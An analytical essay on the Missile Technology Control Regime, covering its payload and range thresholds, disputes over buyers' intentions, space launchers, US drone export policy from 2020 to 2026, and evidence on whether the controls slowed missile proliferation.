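Suppose a company wants to export a cruise missile that weighs 900 kg at launch and carries a 200 kg warhead for 350 km. The buyer has no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme and wants the missile to defend its coast. Raising the payload to 500 kg would increase the launch weight to 1,200 kg. With the same fuel, and with range falling roughly in proportion to weight, the missile would fly

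350 km × (900 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 263 km

It therefore does not meet the Category I test for complete systems and falls under Item 19. This assumes that the government does not apply the incorporation rule to the missile's guidance set. The official starts with no presumption for or against the sale, weighs the usual factors and will probably approve it.

Now suppose a second buyer wants the same missile, and intelligence agencies suspect that the buyer has a chemical weapons programme. The missile remains in Category II, but the official has to consider whether the buyer means to arm it with a chemical agent. The suspected programme alone does not settle this, since a state with chemical weapons may still want missiles for conventional warheads. Orders for a warhead designed to disperse liquid would be stronger evidence, as would plans to base the missiles with a unit that handles chemical munitions.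 If the official finds the evidence persuasive, the strong presumption of denial applies. If not, the government can still refuse because of the suspected programme, or insist on assurances. Another partner with different intelligence could reasonably decide differently.

The last case is a drone with a range of 80 km and a 30-litre spray tank. A full tank of a water-based liquid weighs about 30 kg, or 6% of the Category I payload threshold. The 1993 Annex did not list the drone as a complete system because its range was below 300 km, but the intention test could still apply to it as a missile outside the Annex. The Guidelines do not define "missile", but the regime's broad coverage of unmanned delivery systems supports counting drones as missiles.

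The partners have since added an entry to Item 19 for drones of any range that carry sprayers holding more than 20 litres and can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight. The 30-litre drone would now be in Category II if it could do either. Many crop-spraying drones also fit this description, so the official cannot tell a farmer from a weapons programme by the tank and flight controls, and still has to judge what the buyer will spray.

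The Guidelines now also require governments to be able to control unlisted goods that may be meant for such delivery systems. The United States had urged the partners to adopt this approach in 1992.

### Disputes over a buyer's intentions

Allies can easily disagree about what a buyer intends. In 1989 France planned to provide Brazil with technology from its Viking rocket motor, and the United States objected, mainly because of Brazil's record rather than what the motor could do. A French spokesman said the regime allowed the transfer if safeguards kept the use peaceful. American officials replied that the technology could be used in ballistic missiles and that Brazil had built military rockets out of its civilian space programme before.

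In 1990 the American government was divided over whether to return seven rocket casings that Brazil had sent to the United States for heat treatment. According to Bowen, the State Department thought that handling the casings was consistent with American policy, while the Pentagon considered it a clear violation. Both disputes came before the 1993 sentence and concerned space rockets, but they required the same kind of judgement about a buyer.

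A supplier outside the regime has even less reason to accept the partners' judgement of its customers. Ozga reports that China refused to accept the January 1993 changes, and that some partners therefore did not regard it as an adherent. But in 1994 China accepted the 500 kg and 300 km figures in a joint statement with the United States.

The objection shows that the intention test is unreliable, but a lower weight limit would not have solved the problem. Karpov's thresholds of 200 kg and 150 km would have put the coastal-defence missile into Category I, forcing officials to presume against a harmless buyer, and still would not have covered the spraying drone. A limit low enough to cover the drone's 30 kg load, with the range threshold lowered to match, would also have covered target drones and many battlefield rockets that the partners sold routinely.

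The partners kept the numerical test for large missiles and used judgement for the rest. That judgement is easiest when the buyer has a notorious record, as Iraq did by 1991, and much harder when a friendly government has a factory that could make either pesticide or nerve agent and the exporting country wants the sale.

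## Drones and space launchers under a rule written for missiles

A large rocket or drone falls under Category I whatever the buyer intends to do with it, so space agencies and coastguards face the same presumption of denial as a government that wants a nuclear missile. The regime's founders accepted this for space launchers, whose hardware is interchangeable with a missile's. The case for treating drones this way was weaker, and the United States has spent about nine years trying to get around the rule.

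### Why a launcher counts as a missile

A space launcher and a long-range ballistic missile do much the same work. Each lifts a payload above the atmosphere and brings it to a very high speed. Over long distances the curve of the Earth matters, and the lowest speed that will carry a missile a distance *d*, ignoring air, is

*v* = √(2*gr* × *s* ÷ (1 + *s*)), with *s* = sin(*d* ÷ 2*r*)

where *r* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. For a target 10,000 km away, this gives about 7,200 m/s. A low orbit takes about 7,900 m/s. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can therefore throw a somewhat heavier load from one continent to another. Its owner would have to add a re-entry vehicle and reprogram the guidance, but could keep the engines, the stages and the mechanisms that separate them.

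States have converted missiles into space launchers and have also done the reverse. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was an intercontinental missile, and the United States turned its Atlas and Titan missiles into launchers. India built its Agni missile, first tested in 1989, with the solid-fuel first stage of the rocket that had put an Indian satellite into orbit in 1980.

Some launchers would make poor weapons because they may stand on an open pad for days while crews prepare them, and an army wants a missile it can hide and fire at short notice. But engineers who build a launcher learn most of what they need to build a missile, whichever fuel they use. The Annex makes no allowance for the differences between launchers and missiles.

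### Russian engines for India

The best-known dispute over this rule began in January 1991, when Glavkosmos, a Soviet state company, agreed to sell India's space agency cryogenic engines and the technology to make more of them. India wanted the engines for the upper stage of a rocket that would lift heavy communications satellites to a high orbit. Cryogenic engines suit that job because they burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which produces exhaust at about 4,500 m/s, compared with roughly 2,750 m/s for a good solid-fuel motor.

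The United States objected, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. Neither Russia nor India belonged to the MTCR at the time.

Under the Annex the engine was an easy case. India's upper stage holds about 12.5 tonnes of propellant, which gives a total impulse of

12,500 kg × 4,500 m/s ≈ 56 million newton-seconds

or about fifty times the limit in Item 2. The Annex also didn't require Washington to show that anyone could use the engine in a ballistic missile. A large space launcher is itself a Category I system, so an engine that works in one is a Category I subsystem.

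India replied that the engine had no military use. Its liquid hydrogen fuel boils at −253 °C, so a crew has to fill the tanks shortly before launch, and no country has deployed a ballistic missile that burns hydrogen. Indian officials also suspected a commercial motive, because American and French companies had offered India similar engines.

India had the stronger argument about military danger. Its missile builders already had a suitable solid-fuel motor from an Indian launcher, and a hydrogen engine would have added little to the Agni missile. But if the partners had exempted engines that made poor weapons, they would have had to agree case by case on which engines qualified, and sellers would have pressed them to be generous.

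Russia gave way in 1993 and dropped the transfer of technology, though it later supplied India with seven finished engines. The United States opened the commercial launch market to Russian rockets and brought Russia into the space station project. The compromise departed from the text of the Annex, which puts a finished engine of that size in Category I along with the drawings for it. But it was consistent with the reasoning behind the ban on exporting factories, because seven engines are soon used up, while a buyer can copy a drawing indefinitely. India went on to develop its own cryogenic engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014.

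### The launcher clause of the 2025 memorandum

Under its 1993 policy, the United States generally helped only the launcher programmes it had supported before the regime began, those of Japan and the European Space Agency. It did not encourage newer programmes in other partner states, and it generally did not support launchers in countries outside the regime.

President Biden's memorandum of January 2025, NSM-28, relaxed this. It lets officials support launchers in selected countries with strong export controls and consider helping other vetted space programmes case by case. Van Diepen reads both provisions as covering countries outside the MTCR. The memorandum keeps the general policy against helping those countries build Category I military missiles but specifies that this policy does not apply to launchers.

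He objects that Washington now applies different rules to hardware it has always called interchangeable. Western governments have opposed Iran's and North Korea's launchers because, they say, a launcher programme is also a missile programme. If the United States helps a friendly country build launchers but not missiles, it implies that officials can keep the two apart, and Iran can say the same of its own rockets.

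The old position was not entirely consistent, since the United States had already helped European and Japanese launchers. But those programmes were a fixed group that predated the regime, while the new policy is open to any future partner. The damage should be smallest in North Korea's case, because a 2009 UN Security Council resolution forbids it from conducting any launch that uses ballistic missile technology. It would be larger where no such resolution exists and American diplomats have to rely on the interchangeability argument alone.

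### How the MQ-9 came to share a class with cruise missiles

The regime's founders named target drones and reconnaissance drones beside cruise missiles in the original text. They had reason to, because a state could turn a drone into a cruise missile by replacing its cameras with explosives. Stone and Catchpole (2025) write in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, a Reuters report, that governments came to regard military drones as covered years after 1987 because they fly far and carry weapons. This is only partly right, since only the large, long-endurance drones came later.

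The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft made by the American company General Atomics, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, so it far exceeds both Category I thresholds. The Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone from Northrop Grumman, does too. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) groups the older Predator with them, but the original Predator carries only about 200 kg, which is below the payload threshold.

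A Reaper drone is a much less alarming way to deliver a nuclear bomb than a missile. Ignoring the Earth's curvature, a ballistic missile covers 300 km in about four minutes. A Reaper cruising at 370 km/h takes almost fifty, which gives a defender time to find it and shoot it down. The Congressional Research Service notes that two studies by RAND, an American research institute, played down the risk that drones would spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also notes that it is unclear whether any country is acquiring drones to turn them into cruise missiles.

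The same report notes a concern that a hostile government or group might use drones to spread chemical or biological agents. A drone's low speed does not protect against such an attack, and it may even help with spraying.

### An exemption based on speed

The United States raised the problem with its partners in a white paper at the 2017 plenary and made a formal proposal to the technical experts in March 2018. The proposal would have kept the payload and range thresholds and added a speed limit. Partners would have treated a drone that met both thresholds but flew slower than the limit as if it were in Category II, provided the buyer gave assurances about its use.

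Christopher Ford, then the State Department's assistant secretary for nonproliferation, later gave the limit as 800 km/h. That speed separates current drones from cruise missiles fairly well. A Reaper's top speed is about 480 km/h and a Global Hawk's about 630 km/h, while most modern cruise missiles fly faster than 800 km/h. But a speed limit alone would not exclude every cruise missile, since Germany's V-1 flying bomb of 1944 flew at only about 640 km/h. The proposal therefore excluded cruise missiles whatever their speed and defined them.

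It also needed a way to measure speed, which the Annex lacks. Officials would have used the aircraft's highest permitted true airspeed, in still air and a standard atmosphere. Using the permitted speed is odd because the Annex's definition of range disregards operating limits. A manufacturer might have been able to bring a fast drone under the limit by certifying it for a lower speed.

Changing the Annex takes the consent of all 35 partners. They had agreed on technical matters such as gel-propellant motors, but the drone proposal would have removed the presumption of denial from a whole class of valuable military exports, and any partner that disliked the idea could block it. In a paper reprinted by the New Paradigms Forum, Ford counts five meetings of technical experts, two of another working forum and two plenaries at which the partners discussed the proposal. The Americans revised the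 text several times and presented a new version at the plenary in Auckland in October 2019, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021), the partners did not reach consensus on that version either.

Ford wrote that many partners supported the change and blamed "foot-dragging by some". He complained that even a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up a reform. He named no one, though the description sounds like Russia. The regime's records are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many governments objected, or whether any did so because they thought 800 km/h was a bad limit.

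### The policy of July 2020

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the speed limit on its own. It announced that American officials would treat the presumption of denial as overcome for Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h and review them like Category II items.

Ford defended this as an application of the Guidelines. He argued that a presumption of denial that nothing can rebut is a prohibition, and that the partners had prohibited only the transfer of factories. He compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which a prosecutor can overcome with evidence.

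He is right that the text allows exceptions, but the comparison weakens his argument. A prosecutor has to produce evidence about a particular defendant, whereas the 2020 policy overcame the presumption for a class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. The policy was also meant to win American firms a larger share of a growing market, rather than to keep Category I exports rare, as the Guidelines require.

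The United States kept several safeguards. Officials still had to refuse to export any drone they judged was meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. According to a U.S. government fact sheet on drone exports, buyers had to agree not to arm an unarmed drone without American permission and, for Category I drones, to consult the U.S. government periodically about their use. Ford added that the United States would still refuse to export production facilities for these drones or the technology to develop or produce them.

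The regulation that put the policy into effect for civil drones in January 2021 was looser than his description. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses civil and dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, lifted the policy of denial for the slower drones and for controlled items used in their "design, development, production, or use". On its face, that includes production technology. The bureau expected only about twenty more applications a year, because few American commercial drones were large enough to be affected. The State Department licenses exports of military drones, which are a bigger business.

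The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy.

### Drones reviewed like fighter aircraft

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. Officials now judge sales case by case under the general American policy on conventional arms transfers, which considers nonproliferation among other factors. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department presented the decision as an extension of the 2020 policy and NSM-28 and called the MTCR an important part of American security policy.

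The published descriptions mention no speed limit, so the change could cover the advanced unmanned combat aircraft that Ford promised in 2020 to keep under the traditional presumption. Kratos and Anduril, which Stone and Catchpole name among the companies that stand to gain, are both developing jet-powered combat drones. Kratos's Valkyrie flies at about 1,000 km/h, well above the limit Ford used to distinguish safe exports from dangerous ones.

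The comparison with fighters makes sense from a buyer's point of view. An air force that already has F-16s gains little ability to deliver a nuclear bomb by buying a Reaper, because the F-16 is faster and carries more. But the regime's founders exempted manned aircraft for practical reasons, so the exemption doesn't show that those aircraft are safe. A government could also use the same argument to justify selling a cruise missile to any country that owns fighters.

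In a 2018 speech that the Congressional Research Service cites, Van Diepen warned that looser rules for drones could legitimise looser rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies were increasingly using. He was thinking of a future decision by the partners, but seven years later the United States took a step in that direction by itself, in NSM-28.

### The Commerce rules of 2026

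The Commerce Department eased its controls on civil drones twice in 2026, following an order from President Trump to promote American drone exports. Both times it kept the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds.

The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on the 20th. It let exporters send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, without a licence. Before that, they could do so only for Australia, Britain and Canada. The rule also opened a licence exception for two kinds of drone on the missile control list, those that can fly at least 300 km and those with spray tanks larger than 20 litres. An exporter can now send such a drone, for example a crop sprayer with a 30-litre tank, to a close ally without an individual licence if it gives notice and files reports. The exception excludes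 drones that can deliver at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, which may include heavy cargo drones.

The second rule, which took effect on 13 August, raised the endurance at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours and stopped using resistance to wind gusts as a test (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Fox (2026), in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, explains that drones exceeding the old limits had become so widely available abroad that the limits no longer restricted access to them.

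| Civil drone, after August 2026 | What an American exporter generally needs |
|---|---|
| Flies for under 3 hours and under 300 km | No licence for most destinations |
| Flies for 3 hours or more, but under 300 km | No licence for most Wassenaar members |
| Flies 300 km or more, or has a spray tank over 20 litres, but cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km | A licence exception for close allies, otherwise usually a licence |
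| Can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km | A licence, with case-by-case review if the drone is slower than 800 km/h |

Drones fitted with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment stay under stricter control no matter how short their flight time. A law firm's account on Mondaq quotes the department's worry that an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the expensive part. The MTCR's incorporation rule for rocket motors guards against the same tactic.

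American civil regulations still use the thresholds, but their effect has changed for drones slower than 800 km/h. If such a drone crosses them, the exporter can't use a licence exception, but officials no longer presume that the licence should be refused.

China, the largest supplier outside the regime, also licenses drone exports. On 19 October 2026 it announced revised rules that require a licence from 18 November for drones and airships with specified characteristics and for certain engines, autopilots and technology. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) quotes an official who cited national security and nonproliferation duties and said that China would approve applications that met the requirements. The report gives no payload or range figures, so it doesn't show that China uses the MTCR thresholds for drones.

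### Whether the numbers aged

In his speech *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Ford (2019) makes the fullest argument for reform. He said the founders set their technical limits before text messaging existed, and that a regime that defines danger by such limits has to revise them as technology changes. Drones had since become useful in farming, science, logistics and ordinary military surveillance. Suppliers outside the regime could sell large ones freely, while the partners presumed against every sale. The rule therefore failed to stop drones from spreading, and sales went to countries whose governments scrutinize them less.

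The 500 kg and 300 km figures are less outdated than Ford implied, because progress in drones has not changed the weight of a first nuclear bomb or the distances in Korea. But the kinds of machines above the threshold have changed. In 1987 an unmanned aircraft that could carry half a tonne for 300 km was very likely a weapon, and by 2019 it could as easily be a surveillance aircraft. Ford's remedy was another fixed number, and the State Department seems to have stopped relying on it for military drones after five years.

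Critics in Washington worried most that other countries would imitate the 2020 policy. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, whom Kimball quotes, said the decision would let others ignore international restraints. Senator Bob Menendez objected that it would give deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights. Stohl also doubted that it would win much business, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I does not cover. The later Commerce rules give her some support. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) observes that few of the world's leading drone makers are American, and most of that market consists of aircraft far too small to carry a 500 kg payload.

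Saudi Arabia's drone purchases don't clearly support either side. Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia* reports that the kingdom, frustrated by American delays and conditions, bought CH-4 and Wing Loong II drones from China and the Akinci from Turkey. The CH-4 carries about 345 kg, so a partner could have sold an equivalent without facing the Category I presumption of denial. The Wing Loong II carries about 480 kg of weapons, and its cameras also count towards the payload, so it may just cross the 500 kg threshold.

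The Akinci complicates Ford's argument. It can carry more than a tonne for thousands of kilometres, and Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that the new policy would keep the United States from ceding the drone market to Turkey and China, but Turkey had won its share as a member of the regime. Its exports of the Akinci came after the American policy of 2020, as the critics would have predicted. However, there is no good evidence that Turkey needed the American example, and it may simply have used the discretion that every partner has.

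### What has been sold

The 2020 policy soon led to offers to countries outside the regime. In November 2020 the State Department notified Congress of proposed sales of the MQ-9B, a newer version of the Reaper, to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan went ahead with its purchase, but the Emirati deal stalled, and according to Breaking Defense (2025), President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025 did not revive it.

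Qatar, which is also outside the regime, signed for eight MQ-9Bs during that visit. Jennings's *Qatar approved for SeaGuardian UAS* gives an estimated value of $1.96 billion, including radars, weapons and training. Both the approval and the signature came before the September 2025 decision, so the earlier policy already permitted this sale.

The largest prospective sale is to Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported that the 2025 decision would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s that the kingdom had requested, and General Atomics later confirmed talks on up to 130. Those talks began well before the policy changed, and the reports describe a negotiation rather than a signed contract. General Atomics' *Germany Buys Eight MQ-9B SeaGuardian RPA Through NSPA* (2026) announced a signed contract on 12 January. But Germany is a partner that had already received American Category I drones, so its order is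 weak evidence of the new policy's effect.

A week later General Atomics agreed with Calidus, an Emirati company, to explore building MQ-9Bs and a jet-powered combat drone in the Emirates (*GA-ASI and Calidus Sign MOU To Collaborate on Co-Production of MQ-9B*, 2026). The memorandum does not commit either company to building a plant. If they go ahead, American officials will have to decide whether the equipment is a Category I production facility. An assembly line built specially for the MQ-9B probably would be, and the partners have banned such exports outright. The State Department could avoid the ban only by treating the drone as Category II for every purpose, including its factory, an approach Ford had ruled out in 2020.

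## What the controls stopped and what they did not

If the presumption of denial never stopped much, the American exceptions for drones and allies did little harm. It is hard to tell how much the controls stopped, because the Cold War and apartheid ended and Iraq lost a war during the regime's first ten years.

### What would count as evidence

The controls may have worked where a government gave up a missile programme or finished it years late, or where a supplier stopped selling. But rocket programmes often run late or end for lack of money, and a supplier may run out of customers. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the regime, so the best evidence is a case in which known suppliers withdrew and the programme then stalled.

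Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, lists nine successes for diplomacy based on the regime's standards, but adds that outside events helped nearly all of them. He counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, but Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, an article for the regime's 25th anniversary, writes that China did supply them.

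### Condor II

Condor II was an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina said it was for launching satellites. According to Bowen, American intelligence revealed in July 1988 that the ultimate goal was to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

Much of the technology came from Western Europe. Firms there were still supplying the project the winter after the regime was announced, even though several of their governments had joined. Help also came from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. The partners discussed the problem at their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988, and the United States pressed Italy and West Germany to enforce their export controls. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the partners' embargo and American diplomatic pressure.

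Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a consultant to two UN expert panels on missiles, is more sceptical. In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, written twenty years after the regime began, he says each country left for its own reasons. Argentina's politics had changed and its region had become safer. Egypt received about $2 billion a year in American aid and had a cold peace with Israel. Iraq left to concentrate on building missiles at home, and it took a war and several years of UN inspections to dismantle that programme.

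The embargo probably mattered most in Argentina. The project depended on foreign firms, and President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989 amid hyperinflation, wanted better relations with Washington. Without the embargo, he might still have cancelled an expensive military rocket, but he would probably have inherited one closer to completion, with two buyers waiting. Egypt's withdrawal owes more to American aid than to the embargo, and Iraq's can hardly be counted as a success for the controls.

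### South Africa's missile and launcher

South Africa worked on a medium-range missile with Israeli help, alongside a closely related space launcher. Neither country belonged to the regime, so its members could not end the collaboration just by refusing their own exports. The United States threatened Israeli firms with sanctions and the loss of American defence business until Israel agreed in 1991 to follow the Guidelines. The United States then imposed two years of sanctions on Armscor, the South African state arms company, for receiving the technology.

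Washington also argued that the launcher would never pay for itself in a market full of proven rockets. In a study for the Pentagon, RAND had examined Brazil's launcher and called the economics of such programmes "miserable". It warned that a government with a loss-making launcher might sell the technology to recover its money.

South Africa ended the launcher programme in 1993, according to Bowen, who draws on a government statement from that June. Spector gives the date as 1994. The government wanted to calm suspicions about ballistic missiles and to qualify for membership of the regime, which promised better access to sensitive technology. It also accepted that building its own boosters "would not be the most economical option".

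By then South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, joined the NPT and withdrawn from the war in Angola. It no longer had a nuclear warhead for its missile, and much of its reason for wanting one was gone. The MTCR defined what South Africa had to give up and offered membership as a reward, while American sanctions supplied most of the pressure. Those sanctions relied on the MTCR's list, so the effects of the two are hard to separate completely.

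Brazil's case suggests that the embargo may not explain every delay. According to Bowen, the embargo almost halted work on Brazil's satellite launcher. Brazil joined the regime in 1995, kept the launcher and became eligible to import technology for it. Yet *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) records only two launch attempts, both failures, so Brazil had evidently lacked more than foreign technology.

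### The withdrawal of Western suppliers

The change among Western suppliers is better evidence of the regime's effect than any single cancelled programme. Karp writes that when the regime began, the worst offenders were West European countries willing to supply large booster engines to Iraq. By 2012 he regarded North Korea and, to a lesser degree, Iran as the main remaining suppliers. He thought China and Russia might still be exporting missile technology, but neither appeared to be selling large complete missiles. Domestic politics in Argentina or South Africa cannot explain why Italy and West Germany tightened their controls on exports to other buyers.

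Announcing the regime was not enough to bring this about. Italian and West German trade policy favoured exports, and the United States had trouble with its own agencies. In January 1989 a Pentagon official said he had spent two years trying to get the Commerce Department to control the machines that mix rocket propellant. Enforcement improved after the Condor II scandal, American pressure and the Gulf War. The regime contributed a common list and some assurance that a competitor would refuse the same order. *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* (Sokolski 2002) called the existing controls badly inadequate but still credited the regime with restraining Western exports.

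Compliance was uneven. Sidhu points to Iraq's December 2002 declaration to the UN, which named nine American companies, seven British ones and a French one as suppliers of missile technology, though the count does not show how many of those sales came after the regime began in April 1987. A 2002 congressional audit, cited by the Arms Control Association, found that 65% of members were not reporting their export refusals on time, which meant that other members could unknowingly approve sales that had already been refused.

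### How a buyer gets round a refusal

Refusing to sell a part usually delays a missile program rather than stopping it, because the buyer can find another supplier, smuggle the part or learn to make it. The length of the delay depends on the fastest of these routes. Suppose a government could import a rocket motor and have it working in two years, or develop one at home in ten. If every supplier refuses, the delay is eight years. If a supplier outside the regime can provide a cruder motor in four years, the delay is only two years, however strictly the regime's partners apply the controls.

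Sokolski argued in 2002 that because Western suppliers were already restrained, better enforcement among them would mostly raise profits for firms in North Korea, China and Russia (Russia was a member, but he counted its firms among those operating outside the rules). Similarly, Smith (2001) argued in *The MTCR and the Future of Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation* that if governments restrict supply and do nothing about demand, they give new sellers a reason to enter the market, and a country that has learned to make missiles may become one of them.

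A country that is denied a part can take a very long time to make its own. India successfully flew its own cryogenic engine about twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology. Its military programme moved faster. Bowen judged in 1997 that India had developed much of the forbidden technology itself but would have been much further ahead without the embargo.

Sidhu thinks denial may even have helped such programmes politically. Indian officials justified spending on missile technology partly as protection against foreign embargoes, and India, Israel and Pakistan all tested new missiles within about two years of the regime's announcement. The tests are weak evidence, because engineers must have begun work on those missiles before April 1987. The Indian justification is more persuasive, because an embargo can make a missile programme easier to fund even while it slows the engineering.

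### North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

North Korea, a supplier outside the arrangement, sold Iran and Syria Scud missiles and the technology to produce them. American sanctions did not stop the sales. North Korea needed the foreign currency and was already under a comprehensive embargo, so Washington had little left to threaten.

North Korea soon sold more than Scuds. It developed the Nodong, a single-stage missile that flies about 1,000 km, and deployed it after one test. Graham and Mistry identify the Nodong as the basis of Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri. One design from an isolated country therefore gave two buyers missiles with more than three times the Category I range.

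Karp reports that North Korea's missile exports had fallen dramatically since the early 1990s. He cites Joshua Pollack's analysis, which held that export controls and intercepted cargoes had helped but that a shortage of buyers mattered more. The MTCR could still be partly responsible for that shortage, if its members had made buying North Korean missiles politically damaging. Customers such as Iran may also have learned enough to build their own.

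Some of the help for these programmes came from inside the regime. In 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, which appeared to derive from a Soviet submarine-launched missile. Karp thought this apparent link cast doubt on the compliance of Russia, a member of the regime. Bowen reports that Iran received from Russia components, production technology and plans for another Soviet missile, the SS-4, which had a range of 2,000 km. The Russian government denied involvement in such transfers, and it may have been unable to control Russian firms.

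Iran was still importing parts long after it had missiles in service. American officials alleged in diplomatic cables that Chinese-made graphite steering vanes were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. Karp took this as a sign that Iran still depended on foreign technology, but the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin, whom he cites, believed that export controls could no longer stop it. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a country that can make a part may still prefer to buy a better one sooner.

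Pakistan had help from North Korea and China. By 2006 it had the two-stage Shaheen-2, with a range of about 2,000 km. It had a strong motive to build missiles, because India was building ones that could reach Pakistani cities, and the regime offered it nothing in return for restraint.

The controls seem to have kept some countries on old technology for a while. In 1997 Bowen endorsed an earlier finding by Karp that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had mostly failed to get past designs derived from the Scud and a Soviet air-defence missile, and he expected this to last for the foreseeable future. But by April 2018, according to Spector, North Korea had demonstrated a missile that could reach at least the western United States. Spector lists the missile programmes of North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, Israel and India as the regime's most serious setbacks. He also notes that the UN Security Council used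 the MTCR Annex to define what no country could sell to North Korea, an embargo stricter than the MTCR partners' own controls.

### Counts and systematic studies

The available counts of missile owners are of limited help because they measure different things. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, find that only three states had cruise missiles in 1987. They must be leaving out anti-ship missiles, which more than 70 countries had by 1997, according to an estimate that Bowen cites.

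| What is counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States considering or developing intercontinental missiles | About 12 (late 1980s) | 4 (2012) | Karp |
| States with cruise missiles | 3 (1987) | 23 (2021) | Alberque and Wright |
| States with Scuds (1987) or any short-range ballistic missile (2006) | About 12 | More than 25 | Karp; Graham and Mistry |

None of these rows counts Category I missiles specifically. The last row also compares unlike groups, and part of the increase came from the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left missiles in several new states without any export. The first row records ambitions, which are easier to drop than weapons. Still, the contrast between the first two rows fits the history of the controls. Karp writes that the barriers to cruise missiles fell as the technology became simpler and the leading partners regularly used it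 in war.

Spector's 2018 survey comes closer to a count of Category I holders. It lists ten states with both powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction, including the five recognised nuclear powers. Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Yemen, a few owners of ageing Scuds and possibly Ukraine had powerful missiles without such weapons. Most countries had neither. The survey has no matching list for 1987, so it cannot show a trend. But the ability to build missiles has spread somewhat beyond the regime's members. *Missile Proliferation* (Lewis, 2021) counts nine countries outside the regime with some domestic capacity to produce ballistic or cruise missiles.

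The most systematic test of the controls is *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008), which used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose nonlinearly with the number of bordering states that already had them. Norms arising from the MTCR lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours with missiles. If that is right, by preventing a sale to one country, the partners should also keep demand from rising among its neighbours.

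Barkley also found that surface-to-air missiles made proliferation more likely, because a country whose aircraft cannot get through a rival's defences has more use for ballistic missiles. The regime's founders had regarded air-defence missiles as often stabilising. His data cover only ten years of the regime, and those years include the end of the Cold War, which makes it hard for any such study to isolate the effect of export controls.

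*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017) uses a data set of all the ballistic missiles that countries held in May 2017 to trace how they spread. It concludes that the regime slowed the spread and limited new owners to fairly basic missiles. That agrees with Bowen and Karp, but the spread could also have slowed because most countries that wanted missiles already had them.

### A rule about selling, with none about owning

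The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties set rules on who may possess the weapons, and export controls help enforce those rules. Smith points out that missiles have no such treaty. The partners refuse to sell Category I missiles, but no general rule forbids countries from owning them, and several partners have large arsenals. Smith compares the regime to a cartel and quotes another scholar's description of it as "arms control for them".

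Governments outside the regime made the same complaint. India told the UN in 2000 that the world had responded to missile proliferation with "selective and discriminatory approaches". Pakistan objected that states with the right to deploy thousands of missiles wanted to keep developing countries from building any for self-defence. China's Western competitors exported aircraft in large numbers, and a Chinese vice foreign minister said in 1995 that "limiting missile exports without limiting fighter plane exports is clearly a double standard".

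The terms of membership were unequal too. Argentina and South Africa gave up their launchers before they joined, while Brazil kept its own. The United States made an exception for Russia's long-range missiles but wanted Ukraine to give up its Scuds. Ukraine refused, and joined in 1998 while reserving the right to produce missiles. India joined in 2016 and kept its nuclear missiles. A government studying these cases could reasonably conclude that countries got better terms by holding out.

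In 1995 Canada proposed a more even-handed rule, a treaty banning all ballistic missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 km, but the partners reportedly agreed to reject such schemes. Bowen doubts that a ban could have worked, because most of China's missiles fell within that range, and if China had refused, India and then Pakistan would have refused too. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 was easier to accept because it asks for restraint and advance notice of launches without banning any missile. Sidhu observes that the code therefore seemed to accept that every country could have ballistic missiles.

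It is less clear how much the unfairness weakened the controls. Barkley's results suggest that countries buy missiles mainly because their neighbours have them, and Pakistan would have feared India's missiles even under a fair regime. Resentment probably did more harm among suppliers and transit states, whose help the partners needed but could not compel.

### Delay as the aim

Defenders of the regime answer much of this criticism by saying it was never meant to stop missiles altogether. Smith writes that its members saw export controls from the start as a partial measure that would lose force over time, and wanted to slow proliferation until they could build something more complete. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, accepts that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination but argues that it cannot prevent the state from eventually developing missiles. Both describe the regime's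 effect as temporary, but they disagree about whether that is enough.

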